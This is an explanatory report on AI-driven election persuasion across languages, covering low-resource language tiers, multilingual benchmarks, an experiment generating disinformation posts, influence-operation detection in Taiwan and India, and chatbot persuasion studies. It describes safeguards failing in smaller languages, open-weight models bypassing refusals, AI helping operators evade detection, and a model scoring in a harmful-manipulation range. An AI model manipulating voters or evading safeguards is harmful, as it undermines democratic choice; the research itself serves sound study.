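# AI persuasion across languages and the exposure of smaller democracies

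## What would make one democracy more exposed to AI persuasion than another?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or how they vote. It includes written posts, cloned voices, fabricated video and chatbots that argue with voters. Much of it relies on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce text of their own. The leading models work in dozens of languages, but better in some than in others. The protections that AI developers build and the effort that social media companies put into policing posts also vary by language. Smaller democracies, meaning countries with competitive elections and a small electorate, might therefore be easier targets than large ones, or harder targets if AI systems cannot yet write their languages convincingly.

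Persuasion is not bad in itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, defines it broadly as communication that changes beliefs through argument, emotion or authority instead of force, and defines manipulation as changing what people believe or do without their full awareness. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two in practice, and a chatbot that makes an honest case for a candidate may change votes just as faked content does.

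### From a model to a vote

In an invented case, an audio clip appears on social media two days before a parliamentary election. In it, the leader of the main opposition party seems to promise a donor that she will close three regional hospitals. In fact, someone wrote the script with a language model and used voice-cloning software to read it out in her voice. The clip is a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

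Whether an AI-generated clip persuades people depends first on how well the software handles their language. If it stresses words wrongly, or the script contains a phrase no native speaker would use, listeners may laugh at it. Foreign propagandists had this problem long before AI. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, note that investigators often recognise false accounts by a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error. They also expect language models to help propagandists who don't know their target's language and culture well. That would remove a barrier that has probably long protected speakers of small languages.

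The model may also refuse, because developers add safeguards that make AI systems decline or block harmful requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to other languages. In any language, a determined forger can bypass the developer's safeguards by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

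Once the clip is online, the platform may respond with content moderation, in which people or software detect, label, demote or remove posts. A moderator who doesn't understand the clip's language has to rely on a translation or on complaints from users, and software trained on few examples in that language will miss more posts.

Journalists then have two days to establish that the recording is false and to reach the people who heard it. A country with three newsrooms and one fact-checking group may not manage this, although a correction could also spread quickly where most people watch the same evening news.

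Finally, the clip has to sway voters, many of whom will never hear it. Of those who do, some won't believe it, some settled on a party long ago, and some will believe it and still vote for her.

If the forger works alone, the clip is a single deception. If a network of false accounts spreads it under somebody's direction, it is part of an influence operation, a coordinated and concealed effort to shift opinion. Goldstein and colleagues stress that the message can be true or false, and that the people behind it can be foreign or domestic. They describe four steps from model to target: someone builds a model, a propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist distributes the output, and the audience believes it. This section adds correction by journalists as a separate step because it depends so heavily on the country's language and size.

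Languages can differ at any of these points, and the differences can have opposite effects. An AI model's weak skill in a language protects its speakers, while weak safeguards, thin moderation and slow correction expose them. Some made-up figures show how these effects can offset each other.

| Stage | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| The model can make a convincing clip | 90% | 40% |
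| The safeguard lets the request through | 20% | 80% |
| The platform leaves the clip up | 50% | 80% |
| No correction arrives in time | 50% | 80% |
| All four together | 4.5% | 20.5% |

With these numbers, the small language is more than four times as exposed, even though the model is poor at it. If the 40% were 5%, the total would fall to about 2.6%, below that of the large language. An improvement in a model's skill can therefore do more harm where the later stages are weak. The table illustrates this mechanism but is not an estimate, because real stages are less independent than the multiplication assumes (if one model refuses a forger, the forger will try another). In the full sense, exposure is how far AI persuasion could move a country's election, given the capability, safeguards, moderation, correction and electoral margin there.

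### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few tools for training and testing AI systems, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that researchers who apply the label most often cite a lack of data, but that some cite missing software tools or a small number of native speakers. The number of speakers can be a misleading criterion. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) contrasts Swahili, which has some 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but benefits from extensive documentation and preservation work.

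The best-known ranking comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They sorted languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure raw text and the number of catalogued datasets to measure text annotated for training and testing. Class 5, the best-resourced, holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, which have almost no data. Irish and Maltese are in class 2, and Ukrainian and Indonesian are in class 3. Whether Ukrainian counts as low-resource depends on which cut-off is used. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test protocol for multilingual search, ends the low-resource group at class 2, while *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) cites a classification that extends it to class 3. The latter also argues that the size of a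 language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists in that language.

In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) revisited the classification because its six classes predate today's language models and the amount of web text in many languages has changed a lot since. They counted words in a cleaned collection of web pages covering more than 1,000 languages and sorted the languages into four tiers.

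| Tier | Words of web text | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Too little to train on; translate to English and back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Train an existing model further on the language |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Make light adjustments for particular tasks |
| High | Over 100 billion | Rely on broad support that already exists |

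Zamir and colleagues give Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, as an example of the lowest tier, and Chichewa, the everyday language of much of Malawi, as an example of the tier above it. They call the boundaries indicative.

Scarce text limits a model because it learns how words are used from examples. During training, it predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what actually follows, and adjusts slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. In English, a word like "turnout" appears in news reports, jokes, court rulings and quarrels between neighbours, and the model learns how the word is used in each. In a language with a few million words online, the equivalent may appear only in a handful of official notices, leaving the model with little to draw on when somebody asks for a sarcastic post about turnout.

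Developers can feed a model the same text repeatedly, but this soon stops helping. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and found that extra text and extra model size bring similar returns in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. No language among the six is inherently harder to learn from. Hindi and Swahili simply run out of fresh material sooner, and their progress flattens once repetition sets in. In the group's formula, U is the amount of distinct text and D is the total the model reads, repeats included. As long as D is no larger than U, every word counts in full. Beyond that the useful amount is

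U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ],

where λ is a constant that the researchers estimate from the experiments. However large D grows, the result never passes U × (1 + 1/λ). Only new text raises the ceiling.

Related languages make up for some of the shortage. In the same experiments, Catalan, Spanish and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and a shared script also helped. But Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language in the comparison. A language's tier therefore only roughly predicts how well a model will write it.

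### Three meanings of "small"

A democracy can be small in having few speakers of its language, a small electorate or little commercial weight. These are easy to confuse, and an argument about small democracies can shift from one to another without anyone noticing.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much text is available in it. Iceland and Malta each have a few hundred thousand voters, but Common Crawl's September 2025 snapshot of the web contained more than eleven times as much Icelandic (0.0415%) as Maltese (0.0036%), according to its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Common Crawl is a non-profit whose archives supply much of the text for AI training. Panjabi, which has tens of millions of speakers in India, made up 0.0074% of the snapshot, about the same as Irish at 0.0069%. Having few speakers probably matters more at the correction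 stage, because it limits how many reporters and fact-checkers can work in the language.

In a small electorate, fewer votes separate one result from another, though how few depends on the margin. But the size of an electorate doesn't indicate which languages its campaigns use. Ireland has a few million voters and an official language in class 2, yet its campaigns run largely in English. A forger who wants to reach most Irish voters would therefore work in English, the language that models write best and developers test most. Moldova, also with a few million voters, conducts its politics in Romanian and Russian. Romanian is the language of a much larger neighbour, and Russian made up 6.1% of the same Common Crawl snapshot. Any skill and safeguards that developers build for Romania and Russia reach Moldova too, although a moderator who reads Romanian may know little about Moldovan parties.

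Large democracies can also have many voters who speak low-resource languages, as India and Nigeria do. India has the world's largest electorate, and Joshi and colleagues place Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of Indians speak, in class 1 and Konkani in class 2. Nigeria had more than 90 million registered voters at its 2023 election. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian language technology, classifies the country's major languages as low-resource, along with over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages. Campaigners can also use English in both countries, and Hindi in India, so low-resource languages are only one of several channels for reaching voters. Still, a Hausa-speaking voter in Kano may face every language gap in the chain.

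A language's commercial weight is what a technology company expects to earn from the people who use it, which depends on their number, income and internet access. Danish has about six million speakers and roughly sixty times Panjabi's share of the Common Crawl snapshot. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) lists socio-economic factors, global inequities and the availability of data among the causes of the language gap. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which languages with more text online get better models, which attract more users and investment, which fund further development. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that competition between companies and between states concentrates money on a few frontier models built for a few dominant languages. For elections, commercial weight probably matters most at the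 safeguard and moderation stages, because companies pay for both and can decide how much each language gets.

### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

The last stage, the effect on voters, is the hardest to observe from outside. Platforms can count clicks and shares, but people also share things they find ridiculous, and Goldstein and colleagues call these counts inadequate measures of influence.

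Researchers therefore run randomised experiments. They recruit participants and ask each one, say, how favourably they view a candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns people by chance to one of two groups. One group reads a message that an AI system wrote, or talks with a chatbot that argues for the candidate. The control group gets something neutral, such as a text about gardening. Everyone answers the question again. Suppose the first group rises from 50 to 56 on average and the control group from 50 to 52. The persuasion effect is

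(56 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 4 points.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a news story that breaks during the study, or the experience of answering twice, should shift both groups equally and cancel out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. A study without a control group would have reported 6 points. A study that compared the chatbot with a human campaigner's leaflet might have reported 1 point, or less than zero. Readers need to know an effect's scale and comparison to interpret it, and the studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* differ in both.

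The example also measures an attitude, so four points on its favourability scale are not four percentage points of the vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 35 likes the candidate better but can still vote against her. Researchers get closer to measuring votes when they ask people which party they would choose and compare each party's share between groups. But people change their minds, misreport, or stay at home, and some may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Researchers can sometimes check public records to see whether a participant voted, but the ballot is secret, so they cannot see for whom. To measure real votes, they would have to assign whole districts at random and compare the official counts, which requires many districts and raises an ethical problem if the message is a lie.

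Exposure also depends on how close to the election voters see the messages. An effect that fades in a week would matter much more two days before polling than months earlier. Most experiments measure opinions again right after the message, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

Experiments also guarantee attention, but real campaigns have to compete for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives several reasons why effects might be smaller outside the laboratory: getting a message to people often costs more than producing it, changing one's mind has real consequences, and competing voices respond. Reach alone makes a large difference. If a clip changes the vote of 4 in every 100 people who hear it, and 1 voter in 20 hears it, it changes 2 votes in every 1,000.

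## How well do AI systems write in smaller languages?

To help anyone sway an election in Estonia, a model has to write Estonian that Estonians will accept. Developers mostly publish how well their models answer exam questions in various languages, which is easier to measure than writing quality. Several models from 2026 average more than 90% on such exams, but political writing is a different task. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested how well 16 older models wrote social media posts in ten European languages. English scored far higher than the other languages and Estonian scored lowest, though the best models wrote passable posts in both.

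### Exams in many languages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. One of the best known is MMLU, which has thousands of multiple-choice questions in English on subjects from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Global MMLU, or GMMLU, extends MMLU to 42 languages, from French and German to low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Because the questions are the same in each language, testers can compare a model's Yoruba score with its French one.

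Bad translations spoil that comparison. In English contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. A translator who picks the everyday word for thoughtfulness turns a fair question into nonsense, and the model can only guess. If translation ruins a share e of the questions, a model that knows every answer still scores only

(1 − e) + e/4,

which is 94% when e is 8%. Anyone who saw 94% in that language and 100% in English would blame the model for the translator's mistakes. Translation can also make an exam too easy. A stiff, word-for-word version keeps the sentence patterns of English, and a model that learned mostly from English may cope with it better than with the way people really write.

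Translated tests also carry over content from the country where they were written. MMLU has a set of questions on US history, and its law questions assume American law. A model that answers these correctly in Yoruba can read Yoruba and recall facts it probably learned in English, but it may not know which parties govern Nigeria's states.

Some benchmarks therefore use local questions. Anthropic, an American AI developer, describes two of them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the report on testing published with the model. INCLUDE takes questions in 44 languages from regional academic and professional exams, while MILU tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. However, local exams can differ in difficulty. If a model gets 90% in Greek and 85% in Georgian, it may know Georgian less well, or the Georgian exam may be harder.

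Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports averages of 94.0% on GMMLU and 93.0% on MILU. The less capable Sonnet 5 averages 89.0% and 89.3%. Neither model's card breaks these averages down by language. An average of 94.0% over GMMLU's 42 languages could mean that every language scores 94%, or that 36 score 96% and the other six score 82%. On MILU, if each language counts equally, Fable 5.1 must average at least 92.3% across the ten Indian languages, even if it scores 100% in English.

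But those ten are Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and other languages with tens of millions of speakers. The exam omits Bhojpuri and Konkani, which Joshi and colleagues put in their lower classes. GMMLU covers 42 languages, well under 1% of the world's total, and the languages with the least text probably also lack an exam.

### From exam answers to political posts

A multiple-choice exam tests reading, because the model only has to understand a question and pick a letter. It never has to write a sentence that a native speaker would find natural. Someone who learned a language at school may read it far better than they write it. Anthropic notes in both cards that "output quality varies by language", and an exam average doesn't measure that variation.

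Suppose someone asks an AI system for a post for a neighbourhood group in an Estonian town, complaining that the council plans to close the school. Estonian has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and a post that uses the formal one, along with the vocabulary of a ministry, will sound like an official letter. The neighbours may call the mayor by a nickname, and they know that the last council promised to keep the school open and which councillor broke ranks over it. Little of this is on the web in any language, and some of it may have happened last week. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, so someone who knows the town has to tell the model about later events, as well as any gossip that never reached the web.

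Anthropic also runs a more direct test, in which a version of the model without safeguards conducts an influence campaign. The September model scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seems hard enough for current models and the targets were simulated. Simulated targets would probably be an even weaker guide in a smaller language, since a model playing an Estonian voter may have the same gaps in its Estonian as the model writing the messages.

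### Political posts in ten European languages

Macko's experiment is closer to what a propagandist does. It uses six narratives that circulate as disinformation, among them that the massacre of civilians at Bucha in Ukraine was a staged event, that Ukraine hosts secret American biological laboratories, and that aircraft spray chemicals on the population. Each model wrote posts for and against each narrative, for three platforms (Mastodon, Telegram and X), and for European conservatives, for city dwellers or for nobody in particular. With ten languages, that makes

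6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 1,080

requests per model, and 17,280 texts from the 16 models. All 16 are open-weight. Half of the requests were for posts against the false narrative, so only part of the collection is disinformation.

Three other language models judged every text, and the majority decided. They marked whether it was in the requested language, whether the wording was acceptable, whether the content was good and whether it contained noise, such as redundant material. "Yes" counted as 1, "partly" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The judges also scored from 0 to 3 how well each text fitted its audience and its platform. The averages were:

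| Language | Right language | Acceptable wording | Good content | Noise | Fit (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.52 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Croatian | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Slovak | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Czech | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Slovenian | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
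| Hungarian | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Estonian | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

English leads on every measure. Estonian comes last on all but the first, where Slovak does worst, possibly because models confuse it with Czech. German is second throughout, but on fit it is closer to Polish than to English. In this group of languages, having many more speakers did not raise quality much. Polish has roughly eight times as many speakers as Slovak but does no better on wording or content.

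Macko acknowledges that the judges may work better in English, which would exaggerate English's lead. An earlier study that Macko cites found that scores from such judges closely track human scores, but it used English articles. A judge with poor Estonian might mark down good sentences or pass ones that an Estonian speaker would find awkward.

The averages also understate the quality a careful propagandist could get, because they include several of Meta's small Llama models that produced almost nothing usable outside English. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 1.91 for fit in Estonian, higher than the English scores of ten of the 16 models. Mistral Nemo scored 2.31 in English, nearly matching Gemma 3, but only 0.32 in Estonian. Someone who chose a model by its English score alone could end up with one that does very badly in Estonian.

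The experiment covers successive versions of the same model families, so it gives a rough idea of how the language gap has changed since 2024. The scores again measure fit.

| Model | Released | English | Estonian | Estonian as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 54% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 1.10 | 0.42 | 38% |
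| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 2.58 | 1.74 | 67% |

The gap in points between the English and Estonian scores stayed the same for Llama and widened for Gemma, but the Estonian score rose steeply as a share of the English score in both families. The rise in the Estonian score itself probably matters more for an Estonian election than either comparison, because voters there will judge a post against other Estonian posts. None of the 16 models is newer than 2025, so current open-weight models are likely to do better.

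Many of the failures are also easy to discard. About a quarter of the Slovak texts were not in Slovak, which anyone who reads the language would notice immediately. If one draft in three is usable, five attempts yield at least one usable text 87% of the time. But a foreigner who can't read Slovak has to pay somebody to pick out the usable drafts, or trust a second model to do it.

Some texts contained safety messages, meaning refusals or disclaimers. English had the most of both, scoring 0.19 for refusals and 0.28 for disclaimers on the same scale from 0 to 1. Macko names German as the runner-up, which is true for disclaimers (0.21) but not for refusals, where Ukrainian (0.13) was slightly ahead of German (0.11). The other seven languages scored between 0.05 and 0.09 for refusals. The scores reflect both a model's willingness and its skill, because a garbled reply may be neither a refusal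 nor a usable post. Tests built to measure refusals separate the two better. Refusals also varied greatly between models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.32, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.01.

When asked to argue against the false narratives, the models wrote about as many posts that agreed with the narrative as posts that disagreed. Macko suspects that the request skewed the result by describing the narrative favourably. A small fact-checking group that used such models to draft rebuttals would have to read each one before posting it.

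### Language errors as a clue to foreign authorship

Machine judges score texts one at a time, whereas people who hunt for foreign propaganda look for traces of who wrote it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) spent 64 hours interviewing 72 people in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, they spoke with fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation. In India, as the general election ended in June 2024, they also spoke with people who make political content, including consultants and influencers.

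Taiwan writes Chinese in Traditional characters, while mainland China uses Simplified ones, which merge some Traditional characters. The Simplified character 发, for example, covers both 發 (to send out) and 髮 (hair). Software that converts a mainland text to Traditional characters can pick the wrong one, which suggests that the author was not Taiwanese. Such errors had long been a key clue for people who expose influence operations in Taiwan, but Daepp and colleagues report that AI helps operators avoid them. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to pick the right character, or write in Traditional characters from the start. Goldstein and colleagues predicted this kind of gain in 2023.

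Fluency can look suspicious too. Ethan Tu, who founded the forum PTT and the research group Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts that were arguing with Taiwanese users on PTT and, at the same time, with people in the United States in English. He thought the accounts were probably false, because real Taiwanese people could not have translated so quickly and so well. So even if clumsy language becomes a less useful clue, investigators may be able to look for unusual fluency across languages, at least until operators learn to keep each account to one language. This evidence comes from practitioners' experience and doesn't show how many operations clumsy language used to expose or how many now go undetected.

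Ritwick Shrivastav, a consultant from northern India, told the researchers that local staff used ChatGPT on their phones to translate messages into English for him from languages he didn't speak. The English was broken, but he could follow it, and he now felt able to work anywhere in the country. The local staff still provide the fluency in the local language, and a poor translation is enough for him to manage them. A foreign operator could hire locals and work the same way, and the posts would contain none of the mistakes a foreigner would make.

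Daepp and colleagues add that AI's skill was still limited in many of India's low-resource languages in mid-2024. Claude Fable 5.1's average score on MILU suggests that AI has since become less limited in the country's largest languages, at least in reading, but the score isn't evidence either way about Bhojpuri.

AI can also help networks that push a slogan vary their wording. These networks often paste the same text repeatedly, and fact-checkers have learned to recognise the copies. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT offered a greater variety of words and ideas than a hired caption writer would. Operators in India still paid people to do the posting, because labour there is cheap. Captions only need to be passable and different from one another. The better open-weight models may already be able to write them in languages where they would fail to write an adequate speech.

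### Synthetic voices

A fake recording has to get the words, accent, stress and rhythm right. Listeners already know roughly how a well-known politician should sound. A language model's scores are a poor measure of how accurate the speech will sound, because a separate program often produces the audio. Anthropic's models, for instance, output only text.

Indian candidates authorised AI versions of their own voices for religious greetings and had their speeches dubbed into other languages. Daepp and colleagues class these as hidden uses of AI, unlike the openly artificial songs and cartoons that also circulated. The candidates presumably thought the voices would pass as real, which suggests that speech software was already adequate in some Indian languages by 2024. But their confidence does not show whether listeners found the voices convincing, and success in a language with tens of millions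 of speakers is weak evidence about how well the software works in Estonian or Maltese.

### Fooling a native speaker

An ordinary reader may see one post from a false account, while an investigator may collect hundreds from the same network. Suppose 2% of a model's posts contain a slip that a native speaker would notice. The reader of a single post then has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If slips occur independently, an investigator with 100 posts has a chance of

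1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of finding at least one. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.2%, the investigator's chance drops to 18%, while the reader's experience hardly changes. The last step from good to nearly faultless writing may therefore harm investigators much more than it helps to convince voters. An exam average can't distinguish a model with the first error rate from a model with the second.

People also recognise fakes by their content. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, said she knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was false because a real statement of that kind would have caused an international outcry, and the *New York Times*, CNN and the BBC would have covered it. Better language would not have made the video believable. This check doesn't work for a false claim about a town council, because no foreign newspaper would have reported it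 even if it were true.

Some propaganda does not need to fool anyone. Shrivastav made an image of a candidate deliberately cartoonish so that viewers would know it came from AI, and he thought it still got the message across. In Taiwan, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, worried about floods of posts that crowd out other discussion before an election, which she compared to a cyberattack that overloads a website. Neither use requires language as polished as a forged statement does, so a model could become useful for both in a small language well before it could pass for a native speaker.

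Researchers could measure deception by mixing AI posts with posts by local people and by foreigners who have learned the language, then asking native speakers to pick out the outsiders without knowing who wrote what. Neither the exams in Anthropic's cards nor Macko's experiment includes that comparison. The test needs the foreign writers because they are the people a propagandist would otherwise have to hire. If a model writes better Estonian than they do, it is an improvement for the propagandist even if its Estonian is imperfect.

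## Do AI systems persuade people as well outside English?

AI persuasion works in at least one language other than English. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots arguing in Polish before Poland's 2025 presidential election moved voters about as far as similar chatbots moved Canadians that year, and more than three times as far as a chatbot had moved Americans in 2024. But Polish is a fairly easy case, with about 40 million speakers and plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence of how well AI persuades people in Estonian or Hausa.

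### Conversations before three elections

In the Polish experiment, participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw) to 100 (strongly for his right-wing opponent, Karol Nawrocki). From a list of 18 issues, they picked the one that mattered most to them, such as housing, and wrote why they cared about it and what they thought of the candidates' positions. A computer then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for Trzaskowski or one that argued for Nawrocki. In the standard version, the chatbot's instructions included the participant's answers, so it had their preference and reasons from the start. After three rounds of messages, participants answered the questions about the candidates again.

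The Canadian experiment worked the same way, with Mark Carney of the Liberals and Pierre Poilievre of the Conservatives. The American one used Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, and half of its participants discussed a personal quality, such as integrity, instead of a policy.

The Polish chatbots wrote in Polish, and Lin and colleagues label the sample replies as translated from Polish. The researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions in English, and the software inserted each participant's answers automatically, so someone who knew no Polish could have given those instructions.

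The researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained only afterwards that it had been trying to persuade them. People might be more suspicious of a chatbot with a party's logo on it. Such a chatbot would also have to attract people who weren't taking part in a survey.

### What the effects compare

None of the three election experiments had a control group that talked with a neutral chatbot. Lin and colleagues compared the two groups of participants with each other. Suppose Nawrocki's chatbot moves people a points towards him, Trzaskowski's moves people b points the other way, and answering the questions twice shifts everyone by s. The difference between the groups is

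(a + s) − (−b + s) = a + b.

The shift s cancels out, as it would with a neutral control group, but the result, shown in the table, is the combined effect of two opposing chatbots. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbots.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the whole experiment | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidate preference (points out of 100) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
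| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

A campaign that runs one chatbot should expect roughly half of the difference in preference measured between two opposing chatbots. Compared with their own earlier answers, Poles moved 5.2 points towards whichever candidate the chatbot favoured, while Canadians moved 4.6 points when it favoured Carney and 5.2 when it favoured Poilievre. These changes include any shift that would have happened without the chatbot, which is probably small over a conversation of a few minutes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, puts the American effect at 2 to 3 points. That matches the difference between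 the opposing chatbots, so on average one chatbot moved Americans by about half as much.

Among Poles who talked with Trzaskowski's chatbot, the share who said they would vote for him in the first round was 9.5 percentage points higher than among those who talked with Nawrocki's. The gaps were larger when participants were asked about a runoff between the two men, at 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. In the first round, a voter who warmed to Nawrocki could still prefer a minor candidate. In one sample reply, Nawrocki's chatbot tried to win over a supporter of the far-right candidate Grzegorz Braun by saying that Nawrocki holds similar views on immigration and has the political backing to act on them.

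The participants were not representative of Polish voters. Nawrocki won the real runoff, but only about 41% of participants who had just talked with the chatbot supporting him said they would vote for him, as did 27% of those who had talked with the one supporting Trzaskowski. People who opposed a chatbot's candidate shifted the most in these experiments, so a sample with too few Nawrocki supporters might overstate how much his chatbot would persuade voters nationwide and understate how much Trzaskowski's would.

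### Whether Poles are easier to persuade

The difference in effect between Poland and the United States is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample replies from Canada are in English, and the effect there was only 0.1 points larger than in Poland, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. So the experiments don't show that AI is more or less persuasive in Polish than in English, though they could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

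Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts, just before the 2024 election, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people with no strong view on the measure, those who talked with a chatbot that favoured it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one that opposed it. That is about eight times the effect in the Harris-Trump contest, in the same country and language. The effect can evidently vary far more between topics than it did between the United States and Poland.

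In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was small partly because Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. They add that a contest between two parties may leave less room for movement than one with several. The American chatbot also had the awkward task of winning over participants who supported the other candidate while discouraging them from voting. The Canadian and Polish chatbots did not have to discourage such people from voting, only to avoid encouraging them.

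The samples also differed in their trust in AI, which averaged 58 out of 100 in Poland, 54 in the United States and 42 in Canada. Lin and colleagues found that people who trusted AI tended to move further, and that in Poland younger participants moved further than older ones. Trust can't explain the whole pattern, because the Canadians trusted AI least and still moved as far as the Poles. Longer discussions don't explain why the Poles moved further than the Americans either. The Poles' first messages averaged about 15 words, compared with 24 in Canada and 32 in the United States, although Polish has no articles and needs fewer words to say the same thing.

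The studies also used different software. The American chatbot was a combination of programs, one of which decided whether to search the web before another wrote the reply. In Canada, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a model from OpenAI's GPT series, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or Meta's Llama series. In Poland, they used GPT and DeepSeek. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) show how much the choice of model can matter within one country. In November 2025, they had four leading models argue with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. Compared with people who watched an unrelated video, those who talked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 18.7 percentage points more likely to end up on the chatbot's side. For Grok 4, the figure was 11.8. If a researcher had tested Claude in one country and Grok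 in another, a gap caused by the software could have been mistaken for a difference between the voters.

Comparing the same family of models in Canada and Poland removes part of this problem. The persuasion figures below again combine the effects of opposing chatbots. The accuracy scores, also out of 100, come from an AI fact-checker.

| | GPT | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, Canada | 11.0 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
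| Persuasion, Poland | 7.6 | 11.3 | not tested |
| Accuracy, Canada | 81.0 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy, Poland | 79.1 | 77.9 | not tested |

GPT seems somewhat less persuasive in Polish than in English, while DeepSeek seems slightly more persuasive. But each Polish figure is based on only about 260 people, so chance could easily explain both differences. Even a solid difference couldn't be attributed to language alone, because the candidates, issues and voters also differed.

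Lin and colleagues chose Canada and Poland because both were about to hold important elections and team members knew the countries well. They had not planned to compare languages.

### How long the effect lasts

More than a month after the American conversations, Lin and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 84% responded. About 34% of the change in opinion remained. The figure falls to 25% if everyone who didn't respond is assumed to have returned to their original opinion.

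This calculation follows individuals, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. Someone already drifting towards Harris might have kept drifting during and after the conversation, whatever the chatbot wrote. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because only about eight minutes separated the first two measurements. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups a month later, about 26% of the difference in preference remained, but the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The share who would vote for Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points between the groups, while the share who would vote for Trump was the same in both.

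Only the American experiment has a reported follow-up, so it is unknown whether the larger Canadian and Polish effects lasted a week. A large effect might fade faster if it comes from telling people about a candidate they barely know, since the opposing campaign will soon tell them something else. Or it might last longer, because people who know little about a candidate have fewer old opinions to return to.

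There is no evidence on whether the chatbots changed how people actually voted in any of the three countries. Lin and colleagues told participants before election day what the chatbots had been doing, to avoid influencing the result.

### Facts as the means of persuasion

In Canada and Poland, some participants talked with chatbots that were told not to use facts or evidence. One Canadian chatbot compared Carney to a ship's captain in rough seas and then to a skilled gardener. Without facts, the combined effect on candidate preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The chatbot arguing for Nawrocki without facts moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski, perhaps because vague praise made them wonder whether there was anything better to say about him.

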